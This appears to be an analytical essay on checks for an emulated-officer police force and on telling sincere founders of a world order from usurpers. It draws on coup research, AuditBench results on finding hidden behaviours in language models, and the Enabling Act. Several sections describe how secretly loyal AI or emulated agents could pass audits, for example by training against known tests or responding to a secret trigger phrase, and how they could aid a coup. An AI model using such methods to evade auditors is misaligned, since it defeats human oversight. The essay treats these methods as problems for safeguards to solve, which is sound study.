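When every member wants an abuse hidden, p is close to zero. A reward for exposing it would have to be large, because the members would give up a continuing benefit. If the arrangement is worth 10 a year to each member, and each values a year's benefit at 95 per cent of the previous year's, the whole stream is worth 10/(1 − 0.95), or 200. At 99 per cent it is worth 1,000. Human conspirators retire, quarrel and die, but a lineage that expects to last for centuries may value future benefits almost as much as present ones, and would then need a much larger reward.

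The best fix is probably to give every team an inspector from outside the coalition, chosen by the people it excludes. She would see the same feeds as the rest of the team and could raise the alarm but not give orders. The coalition would object that she might leak its military secrets, but the team's resets and short public messages already remove most of that risk. If she had to choose each alarm from a list of 1,000, it would carry less than ten bits of information, far too little to describe a weapon.

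The coalition could still weaken the inspector by writing the list of what she may report. If the list has a code for uranium enrichment but none for beating prisoners, she can't report the beatings she sees. Outsiders would therefore need a say in the list too, or the list would need at least a general alarm that obliges a court to come and investigate.

### When the witness no longer remembers

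Suppose an officer sees a colleague beat a prisoner, and both officers later return to states saved before the beating. Neither will remember it. The prisoner will, if he is alive and has not been reset too, but two officers will sincerely deny that it happened.

A complaint must be filed before the officers who witnessed the abuse are reset. If officers are reset every seven days and a beating happens at a random point in that cycle, a complaint filed three days later has a 57 per cent chance of reaching a witness in time, and one filed after a week has none. Any complaint should therefore stop the reset of every officer it names until a court has questioned them. Early resets should require a written reason, because otherwise a guilty commander could destroy the evidence before anyone complained.

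Officers could also answer a fixed set of questions before each reset, and a court could keep the recording. These records would have to withstand the enforcement body's attempts to alter them. If each day's record includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous day's, then after someone changes an old entry the later fingerprints will no longer match, and the lineages, provinces and private citizens who hold copies will notice. Fingerprints don't reveal entries that were false from the start or never made, so the court also needs citizens' own films and letters to compare with the official record.

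The most complete record would be a copy of the officer herself, saved just before her reset, that a court could wake. Stored copies could also help expose abuses that nobody can yet detect. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), an interview with one of the coup report's authors, Davidson imagines a company that gives an AI model a secret loyalty. Five years later, somebody invents a better test, runs it on a stored copy and exposes the company. He expects such a company to lock down the old copies to prevent unwanted tests. Destroying every retired template would look suspicious because it would also prevent such tests.

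A parliament that has amended the law wants the old template gone, while the courts want it kept as evidence. The court could satisfy both by holding the file encrypted, with the key split among several lineages and an opposition party, so that no single group could start the old template, whether for a trial or a coup.

### When the tester is the one to fear

Staged situations are the best way to find out what an emulated officer would do with power, but the tester also learns how to misuse her. Someone who tries a thousand pretexts for arresting parliament on her copies, to check that they refuse, finds out which pretext came closest to working.

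A conspirator could also exploit officers who are used to staged situations by ordering a real massacre and telling them it was a drill, or relying on them to assume it was. Shulman's resets erase officers' memories of particular tests, but an intelligent officer will still know that her employer stages them. She has to behave as though every situation were real, and the tests should check that she does.

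Testers could deposit a sealed description of each test beforehand with a court that has no part in giving orders. The court could later open the descriptions to see which of the terrible orders in the log were tests. A terrible order with no sealed description would be a crime, whatever the person who gave it claimed. The court would also have to limit what testers may stage, since the copies inside a test cannot tell that their distress has no real cause.

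Davidson points out that the ideal conspiracy would include both the people who install a secret loyalty and the people who look for it. But the installers might not need the testers' help if they could read the testers' code and train the AI to pass their tests. An AI trained this way might pass the known tests and still fail an unfamiliar one, so he recommends keeping the two teams' work separate. Examiners of emulations would likewise have to keep their staged situations secret from the trainers and invent new ones after every update to the template.

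### Auditing minds that think faster

The coup report predicts that advanced AI systems will do a month's or even a year's worth of thinking in one day. Emulated officers might be faster still. If they ran at 1,000 times human speed, they would experience about 2.7 years in each calendar day. An audit eight hours after an event would come about 333 days later for them. Officers could form a conspiracy, argue over their plans and rehearse them before a human auditor had finished her shift.

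A speed limit would be the simplest remedy. At ten times human speed, the same eight-hour delay lasts only 3.3 subjective days. Manufacturers could build the limit into the officers' chips, so nobody would have to enforce it day to day. Hurwicz gives the example of parking lots with devices that slash the tyres of cars leaving by an unauthorised exit. But inspectors would have to check the chips, and they couldn't rely on the electricity meter, because one copy at 1,000 times normal speed may use about as much power as 1,000 copies at normal speed. Slow officers would also struggle against fast criminals. If smugglers ran at 1,000 times human speed and officers at ten, the smugglers would have 100 days for each of the officers' days.

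Officers could instead run at full speed but wait before doing anything irreversible, such as deleting a citizen, demolishing a building or installing a new template. A 72-hour wait would give a human court time to intervene. It would hardly slow routine inspections, and officers could still seize a bomb at once as long as they waited before destroying the evidence.

Speed changes which acts are reversible. Holding a biological suspect for 72 hours is unpleasant, but an emulated suspect running 1,000 times faster would spend more than eight subjective years in her cell. The officers could pause her until the court was ready, and she would miss three days of outside events but lose none of her own life. She couldn't call a lawyer while paused, so someone else would need the right to challenge the pause.

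Fast auditors could keep up with the officers without slowing them down, but biological humans could not do this job alone. One officer working without a break at 1,000 times human speed would produce 24,000 hours of activity a day, enough to occupy 3,000 human readers on eight-hour shifts. The auditors would have to be emulations or AI systems. Someone would then have to check the auditors, and human citizens would be relying on summaries written by minds they couldn't supervise.

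People can check part of the auditors' work by sampling it. If 300 of the officers' acts are abuses that a careful reader would recognise, humans who examine a random 1 per cent of all acts have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one. They would miss a single abuse 99 per cent of the time. Sampling is therefore useful against habitual brutality but almost useless against a coup, which may need only one illegal order.

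A singleton would do best to combine fast auditors from several lineages with human sampling, and reserve the mandatory wait for the few acts that could change who controls the force. Speed limits seem more useful as an emergency measure, for instance while a court investigates the auditors. They would also be more attractive if the singleton limited everyone's speed, but enforcing that would considerably widen its mandate.

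### Secret loyalties

All these checks become harder if some officers work for somebody else. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar use "secret loyalty" for a hidden disposition to advance one person's or group's interests while appearing to serve the institution, as a human spy does. They worry most about the leaders of AI projects. A chief executive whose AI staff openly obeyed him could tell them to make the next generation of systems secretly loyal to him. That generation would pass the loyalty to its successors, and eventually to the systems that run the military.

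Emulated officers could inherit disloyalty in a similar way. Emulated trainers would probably do much of the updating of templates, and if they were secretly loyal to a founder, they could favour candidates who shared that loyalty. A thorough audit of the officers would come too late if nobody had audited the trainers two generations earlier.

In the AXRP interview, Davidson says that 10 per cent of the force could be enough for the plotter if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis. He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup succeeds by convincing soldiers that it has already succeeded. The plotters seize the radio station and announce that the army supports them, and soldiers who disagree stay quiet because they don't know how many others disagree too.

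This bluff might work less well on copies. An officer who knows that 900,000 others were copied from the same template last week can infer that if she would resist, they probably would too. She loses this advantage if the plotter can alter the news the copies receive, or if the force consists of many lineages that know little about one another.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) reports that researchers can already train secret loyalties into publicly available AI models in a form that evades auditors who only question the model from outside. The paper classifies these loyalties by trigger and action, according to the summary in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*. The trigger may be as narrow as a particular signal or as broad as the model's own reading of events, and the action may be fixed in advance or left to the model's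 judgement. A human traitor usually waits for an opportunity and improvises, so her triggers and actions are both broad. Staged situations are a reasonable way to look for her, but they would be much less likely to uncover an emulated officer whose software somebody had altered to respond to one secret phrase.

Forethought's coup report proposes deep access for independent auditors, along with measures that make secret loyalties harder to insert. Different teams would control different stages of development, and several people would review every change to the code. A separate team would try to plant a secret loyalty under realistic conditions to see whether anyone noticed. The report also warns that if one project were far ahead of the others, only its own AI systems might be able to audit its models, and those systems might have secret loyalties too. Several projects of similar ability could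 instead have their AI systems monitor one another, much as in Hurwicz's circle.

There is some experimental evidence on how well auditors can find hidden aims in a copyable mind. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave each of 56 versions of one language model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator examined every model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each attempt. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right. The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0 per cent with the best tool, which used another AI to write many varied passages for the model to continue. On the hardest group of models, the success rate averaged 22.2 per cent across all tools. Tools that read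 the models' internal activity did worse overall than the best methods of questioning.

These figures may overstate how well auditors would do, because the investigator knew that every model was hiding something. The experiment also couldn't measure how often the investigator would accuse an innocent model, because the set contained none. Sheshadri and colleagues caution that behaviours planted by narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop more diffusely. But a more capable investigator might do better.

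How researchers plant a behaviour also affects the results. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) studied 19 models with planted quirks and found that one tool for reading internal activity worked better on models that had kept more of their general ability. If results don't carry over reliably between sets of language models, they are a poor guide to emulated people.

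A human traitor's hidden loyalty would have developed with the rest of her character, so examiners would have no earlier version of her without it for comparison. The most successful tool in *AuditBench* relied on language models continuing almost any text, which people won't do. Examiners of emulations would have some advantages of their own, since a traitor may remember meeting the person she serves, and somebody might learn to find that memory. But nobody knows how to read such a memory from a brain, and an officer may have a loyalty she has never had reason to notice.

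Suppose that one candidate in ten was disloyal, and that examiners of emulations did as well as the investigator did with its best tool and never accused a loyal candidate. A candidate who passed would still have a 4.5 per cent chance of being disloyal. At the success rate for the hardest group, the chance would be about 8 per cent, only a fifth lower than before the audit. A coalition could estimate its examiners' real success rate by hiding volunteers among the candidates and asking them to act as spies. But real traitors won't volunteer for the study, and they may be harder or easier to catch than people who are only pretending.

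### Seeing an abuse and stopping it

Even perfect detection would not restrain officers whom nobody could punish. Auditors raise p, the chance of a report, in the inequality that keeps a guard honest. But if the penalty F is zero, p × F is also zero, even if the public can watch everything the officers do.

The inspectors Shulman describes can "alert the broader world to defections". In a world of separate states, other states might respond with sanctions, an offer of asylum or military force. Under a singleton, the people alerted have no force of their own, and a court that finds enforcers guilty has to rely on other enforcers to arrest them. Auditors therefore need some power they can use without the cooperation of the people they accuse.

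One such power is to withhold something the officers need. Their machines could stop unless a court and at least two lineages signed a fresh authorisation every week. A new template could likewise need the signature of an inspector chosen by people outside the coalition. The officers would then have to win over the auditors before they could continue, whereas an auditor who can only publish a report has to find someone to stop them. The people who supply the electricity and maintain the machines would also have to be independent of the force, or the officers could remove the authorisation requirement. The coup report suggests similar vetoes for AI, including contracts that let either a company or a government block an especially dangerous deployment.

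A power to stop the police would also help anyone planning a coup. Davidson's plotter, with 10 per cent of the force, needs the other 90 per cent to do nothing, and an auditor in league with him could arrange this by refusing to renew their authorisation. It would be safer if a general halt stopped every lineage at once, including the one that asked for it, and lasted only long enough for a court to hear the complaint. Some weapons inspectors would have to keep working, but they should be too few and too lightly armed to take over while the other enforcers were switched off.

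## Telling a sincere founding from a disguised seizure of power

Auditors must get the power to halt a police force before the force exists, because its commanders can refuse afterwards. During the negotiations, every founder will promise outsiders much the same things: safety, limits on what the officers may do, and a handover once the danger has passed. Even a founder who intends to keep power permanently can make these promises. Outsiders may learn more from what each founder is willing to give up.

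### What a promise has to cost

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, analyzed hiring when employers can't observe an applicant's ability. Suppose half the workers are worth 1 to an employer and half are worth 2. Education doesn't make them more productive, but a level y of it costs the less able workers y and the abler ones only y/2. If employers pay 2 to anyone who has reached level y* and 1 to everyone else, reaching y* raises a worker's pay by 1. The less able workers won't do it if y* is more than 1, and the abler ones will if y*/2 is less than 1. A diploma awarded at y* therefore separates the two groups whenever y* is between 1 and 2. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice, and employers couldn't use the diploma to distinguish them.

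The same reasoning applies to founders. Let B be what a founder gains when other states and lineages accept the new order instead of resisting it. A sincere founder wants a benign singleton, and a usurper wants a captured one that looks benign. A feature separates them only if:

cost to the sincere founder < B < cost to the usurper

Suppose B is 10. Each founder loses only 1 by publishing a charter full of rights, so both publish one, and it doesn't help outsiders tell them apart. Giving rivals a working veto over the templates and the hardware would set the sincere founder back 4, mostly through delays and arguments. The usurper would lose 40, because his plan depends on commanding a force that nobody else can block. She accepts the veto because she still has a net gain of 6, while he faces a net loss of 30 and so refuses or keeps finding reasons to postpone it.

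The figures are invented, but they show how the test can fail. If the usurper thinks he has a chance q of quietly getting rid of the veto before it matters, he expects to lose only 40 × (1 − q) by signing. Once q passes 75 per cent, that loss is less than the 10 he gains from acceptance, so he will sign. Acceptance may also be worth more to him than to her. If it is worth 50, he will sign even a veto he can't remove. Outsiders then can't tell the founders apart, but outsiders are still better off than with a charter, because he has given up the power to act alone.

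Employers in Spence's model hire repeatedly, so they can correct their beliefs about diplomas as they find out how good each worker is. But a singleton would be founded only once, so outsiders who misjudged its founder might not get to use what they learned.

A founder can show sincerity through costly signals, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, divides into four kinds: public commitments that tie the sender's hands, costs sunk at the start, instalments that fall due later, and "reducible" costs, which the sender pays up front but can offset over time. A grand world parliament building is a sunk cost, but it costs a sincere founder and a usurper the same, so it doesn't help tell them apart. Inspection stations in the founder's own capital are better evidence. A sincere founder offsets the expense over the years because she wants the inspections anyway, while a usurper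 who plans to close the stations loses the whole sum. In the experiments in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021), all four kinds of signal improved credibility when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low.

### Cheap and expensive versions of the same safeguard

Most safeguards that a founder might offer come in a version that a usurper can afford and a version that he can't.

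| Feature | Version a usurper can imitate | Version that would cost him dearly | How he might withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | A published list of rights | Officers whom rivals have tested for obedience to it | Update the template |
| Elections | A vote among candidates he approves | Open candidacy, with outsiders counting and officers who will remove him | Ban the other parties |
| Expiry date | Powers that lapse unless his own supporters renew them | Powers that lapse unless his rivals renew them | Replace the people who renew |
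| Shared keys | Keys to some of the machines | Keys without which no officer can run | Use hidden machines |
| Foreign lineages | Foreign officers on traffic duty | Foreign officers guarding the computers and the ministers | Send them home after a staged scandal |
| Outside auditors | Auditors who may publish a report | Auditors who can halt the force | Deny them access on security grounds |

Shared keys look like the best of these, but how much a usurper loses by sharing them depends on what he has kept back. If he has a spare copy of the template and a secret computing centre, he can hand over every declared key and lose nothing. An inventory of hardware therefore has to come first, and it has to cover nearly everything, because even a small hidden force could be enough for a coup.

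Foreign lineages are harder to fake because each rival supplies its own template. The usurper would have to plant secret loyalties in those templates too, before the rivals deliver them. Otherwise he might accept the foreign officers and look for an excuse to expel them later. Rivals could discourage this by insisting that expelling one lineage also switches off the founder's own lineage.

An outside auditor who can only publish reports is little burden to a usurper as long as he behaves. He may even welcome the audits, since a few years of clean reports will make a later accusation harder to believe.

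### Constitutions under dictators

Real usurpers have long understood that they can easily write a charter without honoring it. Ginsburg (2014), in *Constitutions…in Dictatorships?*, retells a Soviet joke in which the Soviet constitution guarantees freedom of speech and the American one guarantees freedom *after* speech. He adds that North Koreans might be surprised to learn that their rights to free speech, assembly and association are guaranteed. Authoritarian and democratic constitutions have also grown more alike in form, particularly in what they promise about rights and independent courts, so it is increasingly hard to tell the two kinds of government apart from the texts alone.

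The text of a constitution can still matter under an authoritarian regime. A post on the Cambridge University Press blog, introducing a book on the subject, describes how such a constitution can serve as an operating manual for the institutions, a billboard that advertises a policy, a blueprint for future goals, or window dressing meant to mislead. The post argues that some of these constitutions help rulers extend their control, while others constrain them.

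A charter can bind a ruler if powerful people below him would notice a breach and act on it together. When a command plainly breaks a written rule, they can all object at the same time. A charter therefore constrains a founding coalition more when several lineages are armed and each has read it. If every officer came from the founder's template, the same charter would only appear to limit the founder's power.

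### The Enabling Act

On 23 March 1933, Adolf Hitler asked the German parliament, the Reichstag, to let his cabinet make laws without it, even laws that departed from the constitution. The text, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images' *The Enabling Act (March 24, 1933)*, contained several safeguards. The cabinet's laws could not affect the Reichstag or the Reichsrat, the chamber that represented the regional governments, as institutions. The president kept his powers. The Act would lapse on 1 April 1937, or earlier if another cabinet replaced Hitler's.

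Hitler was 31 votes short of the two-thirds majority he needed, so he had to win over the Catholic Centre Party. He told the Reichstag that he would use the new powers only in emergencies. In the test's terms, the missing votes were B, and he gave up very little to get them by offering safeguards that he expected to outlast. The Act passed by 444 votes to 94 while armed Nazi formations surrounded the building, according to Anne Frank House's *The Enabling Act*.

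None of the safeguards protected anyone for long. A law of 30 January 1934 let the government make new constitutional law (Reichsgesetzblatt, 1934), and two weeks later the government abolished the Reichsrat. On 1 August, with President Hindenburg dying, the cabinet merged his office with Hitler's. The Reichstag survived in name, but it passed seven laws after the Enabling Act while the government issued 986, according to the Bundestag's *National Socialism (1933–1945)*. By November 1933, voters could only accept or reject a single list of candidates.

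The expiry date failed for the same reason. German History in Documents and Images' *Extension of the “Enabling Act”* records that an all-Nazi Reichstag extended the Act in 1937 and 1939, and that Hitler made it permanent by decree in 1943. Germany's parliament had also passed two enabling acts with expiry dates in 1923, during the hyperinflation, and both lapsed within months. An expiry date therefore didn't distinguish the governments that gave up their powers from the one that never meant to. It might have done so if renewal had depended on people whom the government could neither arrest nor replace.

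Even a usurper's own officials may need some show of legality. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum notes that most German judges, who were among the few people able to challenge the Nazis, regarded Hitler's government as legitimate and thought they owed it their allegiance. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to protect a singleton with officers loyal to a procedure. Such an officer might have enforced the Enabling Act as faithfully as the judges did, since it passed with the required majority. To refuse, she would have had to treat the arrest of opposition members as a breach of the procedure. Her testers should therefore stage corrupt votes that still meet the formal requirements.

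The armed forces changed sides more openly. After Hindenburg died, their members swore allegiance to Hitler personally instead of to the constitution. Hitler had first needed to win the generals' support, which he did partly by murdering the leaders of the SA, a Nazi militia whose chief wanted it to replace the army. A usurper with an emulated army would need to convert only the one template from which its soldiers were copied.

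### What an opponent could see at the time

Otto Wels, who led the Social Democrats in the debate, argued that the Nazis would not need an enabling law if they wanted to carry out socialist measures, because any motion that helped workers, farmers or the middle class would pass with an enormous majority (*Speech by the Social Democrat Otto Wels*, German History in Documents and Images). This implied that they wanted the law for something else, and Wels made the argument without trying to guess whether Hitler was sincere.

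Outsiders can apply this argument without knowing what a founder privately stands to lose. They compare the powers the founder asks for with the powers the stated purpose requires. A coalition that says it only wants to prevent engineered plagues has good reason to put officers in laboratories. If it also wants officers in newspaper offices, it should be able to explain how they would help prevent plagues. Wels's argument is weaker against a founder whose stated purpose is vague or very broad, because "preventing all catastrophes" can justify almost any request.

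A founder's past conduct is also evidence of whether she is sincere. Spence calls attributes that an applicant can alter signals and those he can't indices. By that distinction, a charter is a signal, since the founder can rewrite it, while her past conduct is an index. In March 1933, anyone could see that the Communist members of the Reichstag were under arrest, in hiding or abroad, and that the government had used the Reichstag fire to suspend basic rights "until further notice". These facts were much better evidence of the government's intentions than the text of the Enabling Act. Past conduct is less useful for judging a founder who has behaved well so far because she had nothing to gain yet from misbehaving.

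### Good behaviour while the stakes are low

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd found that two distrustful states can reassure each other through costly signals if trustworthy states will take greater risks to cooperate than untrustworthy ones will. His case was Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million troops. A leader who planned to attack Western Europe would have needed those troops far more than one with no such plan.

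Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested a two-round version of Kydd's model in the laboratory. In each round, both players choose whether to cooperate. A benign player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if she cheats a player who cooperates, while a hostile player gets 1 for mutual cooperation and 2 for cheating. A player who cooperates and is cheated loses 1, and if neither cooperates, both get 0. The first-round payoffs are a fraction α of those in the second round.

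Suppose each player thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the other is benign. With these payoffs, first-round cooperation reliably signals a benign player only if α, the weight of the first round, is between 0.4 and about 0.67. If α is lower, a hostile player does better to cooperate in the first round and cheat in the second. If α is higher, even a benign player won't risk cooperating in the first round.

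In a founding, the stake in the last round is control of the world. The stakes in years of honest reports about one shared laboratory are far below 40 per cent of that, so a patient usurper would deliver them. A transfer that put a third of the world's policing under the new order first and the rest later would give an α of 0.5, inside the range, but few states would volunteer to be in the first third. The comparison is loose, since a founding has more than two players and a coalition could add many more stages.

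The experiments also suggest that people learn less from good signals than they should. Yoder and Haynes found that intermediate stakes worked best, as the model predicts. But players remained quite uncertain even after the most credible signals, pairs of benign players often failed to cooperate, and low initial trust made cooperation harder than the theory predicts. A sincere founder might therefore meet resistance even after offering the right veto.

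### When the founder needs nobody's acceptance

All of this assumes that B is more than zero. A founder who can impose the order by force gains nothing from acceptance, so even a sincere one may decline to give up 4 for a veto that will slow her down. Outsiders who see no safeguards then can't tell whether she is sincere or a usurper.

She might offer a veto anyway because she distrusts her own judgement or wants to be someone others can correct. If she values being open to correction at 6, offering the veto is still worthwhile even if she loses 4 by it. Outsiders would then have excellent evidence of her sincerity, but they couldn't have demanded it.

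Outsiders can therefore bargain only while the founder still needs them. Bostrom argues that a state or elite with a decisive technological lead may take enormous resources for itself and perhaps become a singleton in the process, whereas a singleton created beforehand could have shared the benefits more equally. He also notes that creating a singleton by force could be costly and dangerous while others still have significant power. That danger is a large part of B, and it shrinks as the leader's advantage grows.

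Forethought's coup report similarly recommends that safeguards be in place by the time AI systems can meaningfully assist a coup. It argues that even the most powerful leaders have good reason to support these safeguards while they are behind a "veil of ignorance", not yet knowing who will be in a position to seize power.

The strength of that reason depends on how likely each bloc thinks it is to win. Suppose ten blocs have equal chances of winning a race for control of 100 units of wealth, and that the value of wealth grows with its square root, so that four times as much is only twice as good. An equal share of 10 units is worth about 3.2 to each bloc, while a one-in-ten chance of all 100 is worth 0.1 × 10, or 1, so every bloc should prefer to share. But a bloc that believes it has more than about a 32 per cent chance of winning should prefer the race. Leaders may come to believe this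 well before they have won, particularly if their own advisers make the estimate.

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but gives several reasons to build them anyway. A government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself. Removing some other measures would harm powerful people, who could resist. It is also hard to give a credible reason for removing a safeguard that hardly slows anyone's work. And many leaders might be opportunists who would take power if it were within reach but would not plot for years to get it.

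The last reason complicates the distinction between sincere founders and usurpers. A founder may honestly intend to hand over power and find ten years later that she no longer wants to. No signal at the start could have revealed this, because her intention had not yet changed. A veto would still restrain her, which is a reason to want one even when everybody trusts the founder.

### Turchin's single upload

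In his working draft *First human upload as AI Nanny*, Turchin proposes something close to the hardest case for outsiders to judge, with one founder, one template and a claim of emergency. He assumes that nobody can make a self-improving superintelligence safe, that one is coming anyway, and that only another AI could stop it. To avoid the control problems of Goertzel's AI Nanny, he suggests using an emulated human, whose values and failings people already understand.

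The candidate would train in science and moral philosophy, perhaps for years, and would have to be selfless and comfortable with being copied. Doctors would then end his biological life and scan his brain. If the emulation passed its tests, it would become the "first and only AI", with many copies running at high speed. It would police the world's computers, prevent other dangerous AI systems, and work on problems such as ageing.

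A volunteer's willingness to give up his life is evidence of sincerity only if a usurper would be less willing to do the same. Turchin lists the rewards as immortality, some form of global power and eternal fame (or hatred). Somebody who expects to survive as an emulation gives up little, and an ambitious man would find the rewards more attractive than a modest one would. The sacrifice may therefore be easier for the usurper than for the sincere volunteer.

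Turchin says that nobody suitable is currently known and that a person who looks ideal could be a psychopath, so the search would suffer from a winner's curse. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 really is ideal and passes the selection nine times in ten, one in 100 is a gifted manipulator who passes half the time, and nobody else passes. Out of 100,000 candidates, 90 ideal ones and 500 manipulators would pass, so the chance that the winner is ideal is only about 15 per cent.

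After testing, anti-reverse-engineering techniques would hide the emulation's contents. A sincere founder has a good reason to want this secrecy, because thieves could use the file to build the systems she fears. A usurper would want it just as much, because it would also stop outsiders from checking whether anyone had changed the template since the tests. A split key, like the one for retired templates, would meet both concerns if rivals could combine their shares to audit the template.

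Turchin would prefer a council of different minds, though he says one person, in many copies, might be enough. He acknowledges that people with power tend to abuse it, and he proposes that simpler AI systems record the emulation's thoughts and regulate its emotions. He doesn't say who would choose the council or read the recordings. In the near term, he thinks a secret agency of a superpower is the more realistic route to the same kind of control, but he considers it less moral and expects it would probably involve illegal covert operations.

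### The defence of acting alone

The best argument for such a founder is that waiting can kill people. Suppose a government learns that a laboratory somewhere will release an uncontrollable AI or an engineered plague within three months. Negotiating a world constitution would take years, and some of the negotiators might be protecting the laboratory. If the government already has a tested template and enough computers, it seems wrong to let billions of people die while waiting for an agreement.

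Let p be the chance of disaster if the founder waits, and q the chance that her rule becomes a permanent tyranny if she acts. If the two outcomes are equally bad, she should act when p is greater than q. Suppose p is 0.3. A sincere founder knows her own intentions and may put q at 0.1, so she acts. Outsiders can't see her intentions. If they think four in ten of the people who make such claims are usurpers, they put q at 0.4 or higher, so they resist. Both sides could end up at war even though they mean well and may be reasoning correctly from what they know.

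Outsiders also have to consider everyone else who might act, because a rule that lets one sincere founder act on her own judgement lets every other sincere founder do the same. If ten groups could each found a singleton, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that the emergency has come, the chance that at least one acts by mistake is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

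A real emergency also weakens the signalling test. If a rival's veto could delay a raid on the laboratory by a week, with fatal results, the sincere founder's loss from accepting the veto might be 15 instead of 4. With B still at 10, she would refuse it, and so would the usurper. A usurper therefore has a strong motive to claim or prolong an emergency, which gives him an honest-sounding reason to refuse the safeguard he fears most.

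But an emergency excuses a founder only from steps there is no time to take. Drafting a constitution takes years, but giving several governments a copy of the template's digital fingerprint takes minutes. The founder could also build the force so that every officer stops after ninety days unless a group of rivals, none of them protecting the laboratory, signs a renewal. The raid could still go ahead tonight, and the sincere founder's cost would fall back toward 4. A usurper would have ninety days to get around the time limit, so the rivals must hold the renewal keys from the first day and must have checked for hidden machines.

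The founder has usually had time to prepare, too. It takes years to train a volunteer, scan him, test his copies and extend surveillance to most of the world's computers. A founder who foresaw the emergency early enough to do all that could also have negotiated the veto in the same period. If she reaches the crisis with a finished police force and no safeguards, she chose to leave them out, and outsiders can fairly hold that against her.

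This reply doesn't cover a government that built its emulations for an innocent purpose, such as staffing hospitals, and then faces an unforeseen danger. On the first night, it will look just like a usurper. Its neighbours could demand the fingerprint within a day and a share of the renewal keys within a week, and treat each missed deadline as evidence of a seizure of power, if they are still strong enough for their demands to matter.
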